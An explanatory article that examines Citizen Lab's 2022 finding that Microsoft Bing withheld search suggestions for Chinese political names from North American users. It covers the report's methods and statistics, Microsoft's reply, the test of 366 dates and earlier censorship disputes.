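# Citizen Lab's finding that Microsoft Bing withheld search suggestions for Chinese political names in North America

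## How Bing's search suggestions work, and Microsoft's position in China

On 19 May 2022, Jeffrey Knockel and Lotus Ruan of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto laboratory that studies digital espionage and internet censorship, published *Bada Bing, Bada Boom*, a report on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They found that Bing often failed to suggest the names of people who are politically sensitive in China, including Communist Party leaders and dissidents, to users in the United States and Canada as well as in China. Microsoft replied that it had fixed a technical error and could not reproduce the other examples. The dispute is over why the filtering reached North America and whether a company can confine political filtering to one country.

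### From search logs to the search box

An autosuggestion, also called autofill or autocomplete, is a query that a search engine offers while the user is still typing. In *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020), all Microsoft employees, explain that the software tries to predict the query a user most likely has in mind, mainly from frequent queries in the engine's logs. Microsoft describes Bing similarly in *How Bing delivers search results* (2025), saying that an algorithm draws on the popularity of related searches and also weighs search history, trends, location and language. Two people who type the same letters in different countries can therefore see different suggestions.

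The lists depend on the logs, so a name may never appear simply because few people look it up. Anyone trying to detect censorship from outside has to rule this out. Hazen and colleagues point out that a group can also push a query into the suggestions by submitting it many times, most easily where ordinary users search little. People also type offensive things into search engines, and without intervention the software would suggest some of them to other users.

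Search engine companies moderate suggestions for problems such as hate speech, sexual content, defamation, incitement to crime and misinformation. They find bad suggestions through user complaints, "red teams" (workers who probe the system for failures) and software that looks for queries similar to known bad ones. They then suppress these suggestions using several methods at once.

The simplest method is a block list, which moderators compile by hand and can update immediately. But it ignores context, so blocking "scum" to prevent insults after people's names also blocks harmless suggestions about pond scum. Templates are more precise. The software recognises a person's name, checks the words around it against a list of derogatory expressions, and drops the suggestion if it finds a match. Machine-learning models catch more problematic queries than templates do, but they also suppress more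 innocent ones. Under what Hazen and colleagues call the N-strike rule, the engine offers no suggestions for the typed text if at least N problematic queries appear at the top of the unfiltered list. In 2020 neither Google nor Bing offered any completion for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are".

An empty suggestion box alone is therefore weak evidence of a political motive. Hazen and colleagues give examples of queries that a filter could easily misclassify, such as "prince william trash", which probably concerns refuse collection in Prince William County, Virginia. They also describe how user reports can make a filter politically biased. Moderators commonly block a query soon after users report it, so if a search engine's users lean towards one political view, their complaints will too, which may skew the block list the same way.

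It is hard to say how much of this applies to Bing in detail. The 2020 paper covers techniques in general use and notes that companies mostly keep their actual mechanisms secret to avoid helping manipulators. Knockel and Ruan therefore had to infer Bing's mechanism from its behaviour. They think Bing fetches more candidates than it needs, removes those that match a filter, and displays up to eight of the rest. If so, when a user types a short beginning such as "xi", unrelated candidates would fill the gaps and the user would notice nothing. With a longer beginning that fits only a filtered name, no candidates would remain and the box would stay empty. This explanation fits what they saw, but they knew of no way to test it conclusively.

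### Withholding a suggestion and removing a result

Withholding a search suggestion does not change the search results, so someone who types the whole name still gets the same pages. Microsoft emphasizes this, stating that its interventions here "only apply to search suggestions" and that users can always enter a query by hand.

Microsoft has a separate procedure for removing pages from search results. The company says it reviews each legal demand, puts a notice at the bottom of the results page when it removes something, and publishes figures on government requests. Some of this was already in place at the time of the Citizen Lab study. *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023) reports that in 2022 Microsoft acknowledged removing results at governments' request and promised the notice. Microsoft's account of search suggestions mentions no equivalent. A user in Toronto who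 sees no suggestion for a Chinese politician has no easy way to tell whether Bing filtered the name or hardly anyone searches for it.

Knockel and Ruan tested only Bing's search suggestions, so their findings do not show that Bing hid web pages about Xi Jinping from North Americans.

Hazen and colleagues set out both sides of the argument over whether withholding search suggestions is censorship. Critics treat users' queries as a kind of content and the suggestion list as a place where common opinions become visible, so they see removing a query as silencing someone. Search companies answer that everyone can still search. Knockel and Ruan side with the critics, arguing that suggestions steer people towards some queries and often answer a question by themselves.

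Citizen Lab also has some evidence that people follow search suggestions. During the study, Bing offered oddly punctuated suggestions for Hillary Clinton, such as "hillary clinton-age". Between October 2021 and April 2022, Bing recorded 13,710 searches for that string and 10,212 for "hillary clinton age", which it was not suggesting. Hardly anyone would type the hyphen unprompted, so most of the hyphenated searches must have come from clicks. Many of the people who clicked presumably wanted to know Clinton's age anyway. The figures provide little evidence about the more important case here, in which people don't search for a name because Bing never suggests it.

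### Why Bing filters in China

Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for the content on their services. The rules specific to search engines took effect on 1 August 2016 and are translated into English in DigiChina's *Internet Information Search Services Management Regulations* (2016). Article 6 requires search providers to examine information, inspect public content in real time and support the authorities' work. Article 8 requires a provider that finds clearly prohibited material in its results to stop showing it, keep records and report it to the internet authorities.

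The article relevant to suggestions is Article 7, which bars prohibited content from links, abstracts, related searches and several other forms. The Chinese text includes 联想词, literally "associated words", among these forms, which comes close to naming autosuggestions. Domestic companies filter accordingly. Knockel and Ruan show that Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, offers no suggestions to a user who has typed "xi jin".

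The same regulations provide no legal basis for filtering abroad, since Article 2 of the Chinese text applies them to search services within the People's Republic. Knockel and Ruan also saw no legal reason for Bing to withhold Chinese leaders' names in the United States or Canada.

Microsoft has been in China since 1992. It launched Bing in 2009 and has censored the engine's results in China since then, well before the 2016 rules. When Google was about to leave China in 2010 over censorship and cyberattacks, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that it was overreacting (*Microsoft retreats in China*, AsiaOne, 2026). Bing stayed. Yang and Ng (2024), writing for Bloomberg, described it as the only Western search engine accessible in China and the second most popular there, with a blacklist of websites, words and phrases that extends beyond politics.

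In March 2022, two months before the Citizen Lab report, Bing's share of web users was 6.7 percent in China, 6.6 percent in the United States and 5.4 percent in Canada. Its suggestions reach more people than these figures indicate, because Bing also supplies them to the Windows start menu, Microsoft's Edge browser and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy protection. A filter in Bing can therefore affect people who have never visited Bing's website.

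Microsoft did not disclose how much its Chinese business was worth, and the estimates that Knockel and Ruan collected ranged from about 1 to 10 percent of the company's revenue. By August 2026, AsiaOne was describing Microsoft as retreating from China, though the boom in artificial intelligence was helping it keep a foothold there.

Chinese regulators acted against Bing despite its compliance. In December 2021 they ordered it to switch off suggestions in China for 30 days, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft's Bing told by China to suspend auto-suggest search feature*. In March 2022 they ordered a second suspension, for seven days. Bing gave no reason for it, The Express Tribune reported, and told its Chinese users that it respected both "the rule of law" and their right to information. Suggestions were therefore a regulatory problem for Microsoft in China while the Citizen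 Lab was studying them.

### Earlier reports of filtering outside China

Microsoft had faced a similar accusation before the 2022 report. In November 2009, a few months after Bing's launch, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof accused the company of "craven kowtowing" to Beijing. He wrote that searches for terms such as "Tiananmen" and "Dalai Lama" in simplified characters, which are used in mainland China and by many readers abroad, returned sanitised results favourable to the Communist Party. Microsoft admitted to a bug in image search and, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims It Fixed Bing's Chinese Search 'Bug'* (2009), announced by 1 December that it had fixed it.

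The bug was only part of Microsoft's explanation. eWeek's *Microsoft Fixing Bing's Chinese Search 'Bug'* quotes Kristof's account of the company's position, which was that Bing favored pages from the country where people use the language of the query, so a search in simplified characters would return a great deal of Chinese propaganda even after the bug was fixed. This explanation is not absurd, although Kristof thought it insulted his readers' intelligence. A search engine that favors mainland pages will give users much the same results as one that censors its own results, because it can't find pages that Chinese censors have deleted.

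A similar dispute arose in February 2014, when GreatFire, a website that monitors Chinese censorship, accused Bing of censoring politically sensitive Chinese-language searches on its international version. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft's Bing search engine accused of 'censoring' sensitive Chinese topics* reported that a Chinese search for the Dalai Lama, for instance, led to a documentary by the state broadcaster CCTV and to articles from Baidu Baike, a heavily censored online encyclopedia. The same search in English gave radically different results.

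Stefan Weitz, a senior director at Bing, said in a statement quoted in *Microsoft denies Chinese-language Bing search censorship* (2014) that results outside China "are not modified in any way based on Chinese law". Microsoft said an error had triggered a false notice of removal, but the results themselves were intact. GreatFire rejected this explanation in *No error here*, adding that it had sent Microsoft its findings before publishing them. Journalists and other outsiders repeated the searches and got the same results as GreatFire, according to Citizen Lab's *Jason Q. Ng in The Wall Street Journal* (2014).

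The 2014 tests repeated searches, which could confirm what results appeared but not whether they were caused by a filter or by a ranking that favoured mainland pages. Microsoft did acknowledge that a notice about removed results had appeared in searches outside China, though it said Bing had removed nothing from them.

The episode closest to the 2022 report came on 4 June 2021, the 32nd anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. *Microsoft says error led to no matching Bing images for Tiananmen* (Dave and Menn, Reuters, 2021) reported that users in the United States, Britain, Germany and Singapore got a no-results message that day when they searched Bing for images of "tank man", the unidentified protester photographed standing in front of a column of tanks in June 1989. Video searches also failed, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Famed Tiananmen Tank Man photo vanishes from Bing search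 engine* (2021). DuckDuckGo, which licenses results from Microsoft, had similar trouble, while Google showed the photograph as usual.

Microsoft blamed "an accidental human error" and said it was working on a repair. Hours after the company acknowledged the fault, Dave and Menn found that the search returned only pictures of tanks elsewhere in the world. BBC's *Microsoft says error caused 'Tank Man' Bing censorship* (2021) reports that the photograph itself began to reappear several hours after the first complaints.

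Microsoft's statement did not explain what the error was, or how one person's mistake could remove a single politically charged image in several countries on that particular date. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, found an inadvertent error "hard to believe". David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that content moderation goes badly wrong all the time, but that at worst this was deliberate suppression at the request of a powerful state. A former employee told Reuters that a significant share of Bing's staff worked in China, which later fed speculation about the cause.

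Unlike the earlier failures, the one in June 2021 could not be attributed to the Chinese-language web, because the query was in English and Microsoft accepted that the missing images were its own fault. It also differed from what the Citizen Lab went on to study, since it affected search results and lasted for hours. When Knockel and Ruan ran their main test that December, "Tank Man" was missing again in the United States, this time from the suggestions.

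## Citizen Lab's evidence from 100,000 names

Knockel and Ruan tested people's names because names are easy to collect in bulk and often stand for a sensitive issue. They started from everyone prominent enough to attract readers on Wikipedia. A list of known dissidents could have shown that Bing left some of them out, but not whether it left them out more often than singers or footballers.

### Collecting and testing the names

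Citizen Lab collected the title of every English Wikipedia article that had at least 1,000 views in September 2021 and a standard fact box for a person or an officeholder. It kept only titles made up of English letters and spaces, which left 97,698 names. A similar search of Chinese Wikipedia, limited to titles in simplified characters, produced another 7,186.

Their software then sent Bing three queries for each name: the name without its last letter ("Xi Jinpin" for Xi Jinping), the full name, and the full name followed by a space. If no suggestion for any of the three queries contained the full name, they called the name suggestionless, even if Bing had suggested other people.

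This strict rule excluded Jeff Widener, who took one of the famous photographs of Tank Man, from the censored names. With Bing set to the United States and English, two of the three queries for his name returned no suggestions, but the third, with the trailing space, returned several.

The researchers repeated the test in several locales, which are combinations of Bing's region setting, language setting, and an internet address inside or outside mainland China. They ran the tests between 10 and 17 December 2021 from a server in Toronto and, through a commercial VPN, from one in Shaoxing, in eastern China. Bing allows only the mainland China region from a Chinese address. From that address, they compared the domestic version, which tends to treat Latin letters as pinyin (the standard romanized spelling of Chinese), with the China international version, which mostly treats them as English words.

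The American results therefore come from a machine in Toronto with Bing set to the United States. Vice wrongly reported that the researchers had connected from the United States. The error probably doesn't matter, because Knockel and Ruan knew of no case in which a user's location changed the filtering, apart from whether the user was in mainland China.

### Telling filtered names from obscure ones

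A name can lack search suggestions because of ordinary moderation or because too few people search for it. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024) found signs of moderation in Google, which offered no suggestions for any of the seven sexual-orientation groups tested. It also found signs of a lack of searches in Baidu, which offered none for "boomers", "hipsters" or "blondes", groups that are probably unfamiliar to most Chinese users.

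Knockel and Ruan excluded obscure names using Bing's search counts, which it calls impressions. Bing's *Webmaster Tools announces new features* (2012) describes these as raw, unrounded figures for ordinary searches, available by country for the previous six months. The researchers counted a name without suggestions as censored if it had at least 35 impressions in the region over that period. With Bing set to the United States and English, 32 of the 374 Chinese-character names without suggestions met this threshold, as did 653 of the 2,183 English-letter names without suggestions.

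Citizen Lab's researchers chose a cut-off of 35 after looking at the data. Above it, names without suggestions tended to fall into recognisable groups, such as erotic performers and Chinese political figures, while those below it more often had no obvious reason to be filtered. Choosing the cut-off this way is partly circular, because the names above it were bound to look like targets. The researchers reported results only for that cut-off.

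The threshold can also hide filtering. People click on suggestions, so a name that Bing never suggests will probably be searched less and may drop below 35 impressions as a result.

Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) describes a cleaner method for detecting censorship in search results, which is to search Bing for pages that contain either "microsoft" or the suspect phrase. Many pages contain "microsoft", so if Bing returns nothing, the phrase must have triggered a filter. The 2022 study of search suggestions had no such control and had to rely on popularity instead.

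### Chinese-character names

Thirty of the 32 Chinese-character names counted as censored in the US English locale were in the category the researchers called Chinese political, meaning Communist Party leaders, dissidents, activists and religious figures who are sensitive in China. The other two were an entertainer and a politician from another country.

The most searched of the 32 was Zhang Gaoli, a former vice premier. The tennis player Peng Shuai had accused him of sexual assault on 2 November 2021, five weeks before the test, and the case was in the news worldwide. The list also included the former presidents Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, the fallen security chief Zhou Yongkang, and Zhao Ziyang, the party leader ousted in 1989.

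The method selects for names that people read about and search for, and Chinese politicians might be common among such names anyway. To check, Knockel and Ruan randomly drew 120 names that Bing did suggest, using the same requirements for Wikipedia views and Bing searches. Only 11 of the 120 (9.2 percent) were Chinese political names, compared with 93.8 percent of the censored names. This also reduces the worry about the cut-off, since the comparison names had to pass it too.

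The researchers tested the difference with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed arising by chance. The two groups together contain 152 names, 41 of them political. A random draw of 32 names would include about nine political ones on average, and the probability of it including 30 or more is 2.61 × 10^-20. The researchers wrote of a similarly small probability that a typing error in their own document was a more likely explanation than chance.

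That result rules out the explanation that Bing was failing to suggest names uniformly at random. Knockel and Ruan write that Bing "is targeting" politically sensitive names, but in their discussion of limitations they make the more modest claim that, even if an innocent cause turned up, Bing would still be failing to suggest these people disproportionately often. The statistics directly support the modest claim, while claims about purpose, such as that anyone at Microsoft meant to filter these names for Americans, need other evidence.

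The test also assumes that each name is a separate observation, according to *Fisher's exact test of independence*, the handbook page the researchers cite. Names on a shared block list are not separate in this sense, and neither are names lost together when a batch of data goes missing, so the exact probability shouldn't be taken literally. The researchers also used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The same page advises against such tests, but a two-tailed test gives the same answer here because no result in the opposite direction would be as improbable.

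A more practical concern is that the researchers sorted the names themselves. They drew up the categories after reading the censored names, and sorted those names before picking the comparison group. Some decisions were debatable, such as classing Li Dazhao, who co-founded the Communist Party and died in 1927, as Chinese political when there was also a category for historical figures. But the gap is too wide for such decisions to explain. Moving every historical figure, public figure and foreign politician in the comparison group into the political category would bring it to only 46 of the 120 names, or 38 percent.

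Of the 32 names censored in the United States, 93.8 percent were Chinese political names and 6.2 percent were other names. Vice mistakenly reported that 93.8 percent of the Chinese political names were censored, along with 6.2 percent of the others. Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing accused of censoring searches for Chinese politicians* reported the percentages correctly and printed the table.

The difference matters because Vice's version suggests an almost complete ban. Bing failed to suggest 30 of the table's 41 political names, or 73 percent. The true share is at most that, because the 11 names with suggestions come from a sample of a larger pool. If the pool held 1,200 names, about 110 of them would be political and the share censored would be nearer 21 percent. Knockel and Ruan also say that Bing left many sensitive names uncensored.

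### English-letter names

Chinese political censorship is less obvious among the English-letter names. The researchers sorted 641 of the 653 names censored in the US English locale into categories, but did not explain what happened to the other 12. Only 11 of the 641 were Chinese political names. Most (433) concerned eroticism, a category that includes pornography, glamour modelling and burlesque. Another 160 were collateral censorship, in which a harmless name, such as "Dick Cheney", contains a filtered word.

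In order of search volume, these 11 were:

- Xi Jinping
- Tank Man
- Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor who warned colleagues about early COVID-19 infections
- Jiang Zemin
- Guo Wengui, an exiled billionaire
- Liu Xiaobo, the late Nobel Peace Prize winner
- Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, whom the Dalai Lama recognised as the 11th Panchen Lama
- Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China
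- Li Yuanchao, a former vice president
- Rebiya Kadeer, a Uyghur activist
- Chai Ling, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests

Xi was the seventh most searched of all the censored English-letter names, so a shortage of searches cannot explain the omission. In October 2021, when the researchers typed "president xi" and a space, Bing suggested the possessive "president xi jinping's" and the misspelling "president xi jing", but not "president xi jinping". This looks much more like a badly written filter on an exact string than a gap in Bing's data.

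The statistical test on the full list was inconclusive. Chinese political names made up 11 of the 641 censored names and 1 of the 120 comparison names, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time (p = 0.412). The test was unlikely to detect an effect because the two groups together contained hundreds of erotic and collateral names but only 12 Chinese political ones. Even if all 12 had been among the censored names, that split would occur by chance about one time in eight.

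### The pinyin test

The missing suggestions could also have had an innocent explanation. Bing's software may have been bad at completing Chinese names in Latin letters, and eight of the 11 political names are in pinyin, all except Tank Man, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima and Rebiya Kadeer.

Knockel and Ruan tested whether Bing handled pinyin badly in general by comparing pinyin names only with other pinyin names. If it did, Bing should have failed to suggest Chinese singers and actors as often as Chinese politicians, but all eight of the censored pinyin names were political. Among 120 pinyin names that Bing did suggest, 64 belonged to entertainers, 26 to public figures, 12 to historical figures and only 18 to Chinese political figures.

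The calculation is short enough to do by hand. The two groups contain 128 names, of which 26 are political (the 8 censored and 18 of the others). Suppose that Bing had lost eight of the 128 at random. The chance that the first was political is 26/128. If it was, 25 political names remain among 127, so the chance for the second is 25/127, and so on down to 19/121 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives the same result as dividing the number of ways to choose eight political names by the number of ways to choose any eight:

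C(26,8) / C(128,8) = 1,562,275 / 1,429,702,652,400 ≈ 1.09 × 10^-6

That is a little over one in a million. If eight names had been lost at random, fewer than two would have been political on average.

The result is convincing despite the small number of names. The researchers ran six tests in all and got this result only after a broader test had failed, but multiplying the probability by six to correct for the number of tests still leaves it below one in 100,000. The result also doesn't depend much on how they sorted the names. Moving every public and historical figure in the comparison group into the political category would raise the probability to about 0.3 percent, still well below the usual 5 percent standard.

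Poor handling of pinyin therefore cannot account for the pattern, and Bing did suggest 18 of the political names in the comparison group. However, this test cannot distinguish a deliberate filter from a fault confined to data about Chinese politics. Vice's article mentioned only that the researchers had not found similar levels of censorship for English-letter names, omitting their strongest evidence about those names.

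### Differences between settings

Knockel and Ruan ran statistical tests only for the US English locale, which they presumed to be the most common in North America. They gave only counts for the other locales. The table shows how many of the names counted as censored were Chinese political names.

| Bing setting and place of testing | Chinese-character names | English-letter names |
|---|---|---|
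| China domestic, from Shaoxing | 119 of 146 | not tested |
| China international, from Shaoxing | 110 of 142 | 8 of 162 |
| China domestic, from Toronto | 63 of 73 | not tested |
| China international, from Toronto | 49 of 59 | 6 of 159 |
| United States, English | 30 of 32 | 11 of 641 |
| United States, simplified Chinese | 5 of 33 | 4 of 623 |
| Canada, English | 30 of 39 | 1 of 452 |
| Canada, simplified Chinese | 39 of 47 | 3 of 575 |

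The researchers warn against using the table to compare regions, because a name can count as censored only where enough people search for it. This caution applies to the count of filtered Chinese political names, which is about four times as high for China as for the United States. The English-letter names illustrate the problem. The China international version and the US English locale each had 2,183 names without suggestions, but 653 of these passed the threshold in the United States and only about 160 did in China, where fewer people search Bing for Western celebrities.

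Comparisons within one region setting are safer because the search counts are the same. When set to its domestic version for China, Bing censored 146 Chinese-character names from an internet address in Shaoxing and half as many, 73, from one in Toronto. The names censored from Toronto included 63 political ones.

The result for the United States with Bing set to simplified Chinese is the hardest to fit into a simple explanation. Only 5 of the 33 censored Chinese-character names were political, and 18 concerned eroticism. The political share, 15 percent, is not far above the 9 percent in the comparison group for the English setting. Since both settings use American search counts, Bing must have suggested to users who had chosen Chinese at least 25 of the 30 political names it withheld from users who had chosen English. A policy of keeping Chinese politics from Chinese readers in America would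 presumably have done the reverse.

In Canada, unlike in the United States, political names dominated the censored Chinese-character names under both language settings. The list of names also differed somewhat. Xi Jinping's name in Chinese characters was the second most searched censored name in the Canada English locale, but it is missing from the American top ten. There is little Canadian evidence for English-letter names, with one political name in the English setting and three in the Chinese one.

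### Changes over time

The experiment covered a single week. Knockel and Ruan found that the political names affected in each region changed over time, so by the time their report appeared, Bing may have restored suggestions for some of the people listed and begun withholding them for others. The researchers published the names they found in each locale, so others can check how they sorted them, but repeating the searches later would not test Bing as it was during the experiment.

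Some of the filtering persisted. In October 2021, Bing showed no suggestions referring to Xi Jinping when an American user typed "xi", and the December test found much the same. In May 2022, typing "mr xi j" still produced only misspellings and versions of the name with an apostrophe.

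## Microsoft's explanation and the researchers' answer

On 10 May 2022, Knockel and Ruan sent Microsoft a letter with questions about censorship on Bing and promised to publish the company's answer in full. Microsoft replied by email on 17 May. The next day the researchers ran one more experiment, on calendar dates, and on 19 May they published their report with an appendix responding to the email.

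### Microsoft's case

Microsoft gave its fullest press explanation to Vice. It said it had corrected a "technical error", a misconfiguration that may have kept "a small number of users" from seeing some valid suggestions. The company thanked Citizen Lab for reporting the error, but said it had tried "multiple scenarios" and could not reproduce the other examples. It added that a missing suggestion has not necessarily been blocked, because suggestions depend largely on the query and on what "other local users are searching for".

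Microsoft did not say which suggestions were missing, how many users were affected, when the error began or what the faulty setting was. Vice asked specifically why Bing was not suggesting certain politically sensitive Chinese names to users in the United States, but the company did not answer.

According to CNET's *Microsoft's Bing Applied China's Political Censorship to Some North American Searches* (2022), Microsoft told a Wall Street Journal reporter that the error had subjected people outside China to settings meant for that country. If so, the company conceded the researchers' main point. But CNET was paraphrasing the Journal's reporting, and the spokeswoman's quoted words do not mention China. Thubron, in *Report says Microsoft is censoring politically sensitive Chinese names in the US*, wrote that Microsoft was again blaming "human error", as it had for the missing Tank Man images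 in 2021, but the statement in the same article mentions only a misconfiguration.

Knockel told Vice he was happy that the research had led Microsoft to find and fix a fault. He accepted that some of the December findings no longer held in May because the filtering fluctuates, but added that it does not always fluctuate downward. Otherwise, he knew of no change in Bing's overall tendency to censor politically sensitive suggestions outside China. In a comment quoted by Thubron, he also held Microsoft responsible for any accidental leak, because without censorship in China there would have been nothing to leak.

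### Checking the explanation against the December findings

The phrase "a small number of users" is hard to check without knowing what Microsoft counted. The omissions that Knockel and Ruan recorded varied with Bing's region and language settings, so they should have affected anyone using the same settings at the time. The researchers saw them several times between October 2021 and May 2022, both on Bing's website and in other products. A fault confined to a few users would probably not appear so regularly. Microsoft may have fixed a narrower fault and described that one accurately, or it may have meant that few Americans look up Chinese politicians on Bing.

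Microsoft's failure to reproduce the other examples proves little about how Bing behaved in December, five months earlier. The result also depends on whether Microsoft copied the researchers' settings exactly, and it did not describe the scenarios it tried. In December, switching the language to simplified Chinese was enough to restore most of the political names missing in the United States.

However, the researchers could also use fluctuation to explain away any failed attempt to repeat their work. Their case is stronger for omissions that persisted for months, such as the one for Xi Jinping's name in English letters.

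Microsoft's general point about local users is sound. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) notes that Google similarly says it bases its suggestions primarily on earlier searches on the same topic in a similar location. The study treats suggestions as an approximate picture of what people want to know. By that reasoning, Bing may leave out a Chinese politician's name in the United States simply because Americans rarely search for it.

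The researchers set their threshold of 35 searches in six months to rule out low demand, but that is little more than one search a week, so Microsoft could be right about names near the threshold. Some of the comparison names may also have been far more popular, since the researchers did not match the two groups by search volume. But low demand is a poor explanation for a name as heavily searched as Xi Jinping's, and it doesn't explain why the missing Chinese-character names were nearly all political. Americans who use Bing in English presumably search for few Chinese singers in Chinese characters either, yet Bing suggested many of them.

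Microsoft was also right that a missing suggestion is not always a blocked one, and Knockel and Ruan allowed for this. For example, Bing did not suggest the actor Gordon Ramsey because suggestions for the better-known chef Gordon Ramsay displaced his, but he did appear when they typed "Gordon Ramsey actor". The researchers put ten of the 641 English-letter names they sorted for the United States in this "overshadowed" category. Such cases show that the method can misjudge individual names, but they don't explain why the errors would fall mainly on names that are sensitive in China.

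### The test of 366 dates

Knockel and Ruan had noticed that "falun", "tiananmen" and "june fourth" were also affected when Bing was set to American English. References to 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, are among the most commonly censored on the Chinese internet.

On 18 May, the day after Microsoft's reply, the researchers tested all 366 days of the year, written as "january first", "january second" and so on. Dates make a good test because the full list is short and nearly all are politically neutral. The researchers sent Bing the same three kinds of query they had used for the names, which made 1,098 queries in each of three settings, all from North America.

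With Bing set to the United States and English, "june fourth" returned no suggestions, with or without the trailing space. The shortened "june fourt" returned some suggestions, but June fourth was not among them. None of the other 365 dates failed on any query. Bing's China international version failed on exactly the same three queries.

With Bing set to Canada and English, by contrast, every query returned at least one suggestion, and the full "june fourth" worked normally. Two queries, "june fourt" and "july twenty fourth" followed by a space, returned only suggestions that left out the date. The researchers knew of no political significance for 24 July in China, so Bing probably drops dates occasionally for reasons unrelated to politics. One failed query about 4 June is therefore weak evidence of filtering in Canada.

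The American result is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's explanation based on local users' searches. Americans have no obvious reason to search for 4 June less often than every other date of the year, including 29 February. Because the test compares 4 June with other dates, it does not depend on Bing's search counts or on the researchers' judgment about which names are political.

Knockel and Ruan already knew that "june fourth" was affected, and on 18 May they learned that the other dates were not. If Bing had lost suggestions for one date at random, the chance of it being 4 June would have been one in 366, or about 0.3 percent. This figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers did not say how many other sensitive terms they had tried first.

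The test shows that at least one politically sensitive term was still missing in the United States after Microsoft had reported correcting the error. It does not rule out a partial fix, because the researchers had no full set of dates from before the fix for comparison and did not report retesting the names afterwards. Microsoft may have restored many names but missed this date, or the correction may have taken more than a day to reach every part of Bing.

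Repeating the test over several weeks would have helped distinguish a lasting filter from a temporary fault. Citizen Lab's April 2023 study of Bing examined search results inside China and cited the earlier work on suggestions, but did not repeat it elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a later test of Bing's suggestions outside China, so it is unclear whether the filtering in North America continued after May 2022.

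### How much a missing suggestion matters

Some coverage made the finding sound more serious than it was. International Business Times wrote that Microsoft might be censoring not just suggestions but also search results in the United States about Chinese dissidents. Many Americans still searched for Xi Jinping by typing his name.

The effect of a missing suggestion therefore depends on how much people rely on suggestions to decide what to search for. Knockel and Ruan looked for evidence of this reliance in the oddly punctuated suggestions for Hillary Clinton and similar ones for Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist who runs the website Infowars. The table gives Bing's search counts from October 2021 to April 2022.

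| Query | Did Bing suggest it? | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| hillary clinton-age | Yes | 13,710 |
| hillary clinton age | No | 10,212 |
| hillary clinton's age | Unclear | 1,637 |
| hillary clinton/age | Yes | 51 |
| alex jones+infowars and alex jones infowars | Only the version with a plus sign | 41,165 together |
| alex jones-infowars | Yes | 19,438 |
| alex jones-youtube | Yes | 150 |
| alex jones youtube | No | 20 |
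| alex jones/911 | Yes | 0 |
| alex jones 911 | No | 0 |

Two of the Infowars queries have the same figure because Bing's data do not distinguish a plus sign from a space. It is unclear whether Bing suggested the third Clinton query, because the researchers marked it as not suggested in their count but included it in their list of Bing's December suggestions.

The Jones figures add to the evidence that people click on Bing's suggestions, but the effect varies widely. "Hillary clinton-age" was first in the December list and "hillary clinton/age" was last, which may explain why the first drew thousands of searches and the last drew 51. The 10,212 searches for the normally spaced version show that many people type what they want without prompting. Filtering probably matters less for a famous person like Xi Jinping than for someone like the Uyghur activist Rebiya Kadeer, whom a user might discover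 only through a suggestion.

### Searches during China's suspension of suggestions

China's first suspension of Bing's suggestions let the researchers see what happened when the suggestions disappeared altogether. Microsoft announced the suspension on the Chinese social media platform WeChat on 17 December 2021 without giving a reason, the South China Morning Post reported. That was also the last day of the researchers' test of names, but the suspension does not seem to have spoiled it, because Bing's domestic version still suggested all but 441 of the 7,186 Chinese-character names over the researchers' connection in Shaoxing.

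Knockel and Ruan began with harmless queries that Bing normally suggested about onions, watermelons and durians. They compared how often people searched for them before, during and after the suspension. Longer queries were generally the most affected, probably because few people would type them in full without a suggestion. Comparing queries about the same food reduces the risk of mistaking a seasonal change in demand for an effect of the suspension.

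They then examined suggestions for Falun Gong. When a user in China typed the name in Chinese characters, Bing offered suggestions such as "Falun Gong dangers", "Falun Gong common illegal propaganda materials" and "When was the Falun Gong cult banned?" The researchers found no searches for any of the suggestions during the four weeks of the suspension. They concluded that Bing's suggestions were leading users to search for these phrases rather than reflecting what users already searched for.

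That is plausible, since few people would spontaneously search for "common illegal propaganda materials". But Bing's figures for these queries were erratic, so some of the gap may be due to chance. The researchers used the raw figures because Bing's own charts leave out weeks with no searches and connect the remaining points, which would have hidden the gap.

Bing offered no suggestions for the same characters when set to English in the United States or Canada. Google in Canada offered ten, including the movement's official website, its sources of funding and "The truth about Falun Gong". Knockel and Ruan considered Google's list well balanced but warned against reading too much into the comparison, because the two search engines have different software and users.

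The second suspension could also have been used to check these results. Rappler reported that Chinese users first noticed it on 19 March 2022, within the period covered by the search counts. Knockel and Ruan discussed only the first suspension, though a single week would have been a weak test anyway.

The researchers presented this evidence as illustrative cases, without the statistical tests they had used for the names. They acknowledged that one could divide people into two groups and show suggestions to only one, but thought this unnecessary because Bing had in effect already run the experiment. That overstates the evidence, since nobody assigned the users at random. The cases show that people follow suggestions, but not how many Americans would have looked up a Chinese dissident if Bing had suggested the name.

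### Windows, Edge and DuckDuckGo

The omissions also affected people who did not use Bing's website. In Windows 10 and 11, the Start menu searches the web through Bing as well as the user's own programs and documents. Knockel and Ruan found that the suggestions there varied with the country chosen in the Windows settings. Typing "xi j" produced web suggestions with Canada selected but none with the United States selected.

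With Canadian English settings, Microsoft's Edge browser offered no suggestions containing Xi Jinping's name in Chinese characters. Edge appeared to choose the region from the user's internet address, and the researchers found no setting that would let a user avoid a regional filter by selecting another country.

In Canada, DuckDuckGo returned no suggestions for "xi" followed by a space when its region was left at the default, "All regions". When the researchers selected the United States or Canada as the region, its suggestions appeared to match those on Bing's website for that country, including the omissions. They did not test DuckDuckGo extensively, and they reported no test of Yahoo, which also used Bing's data.

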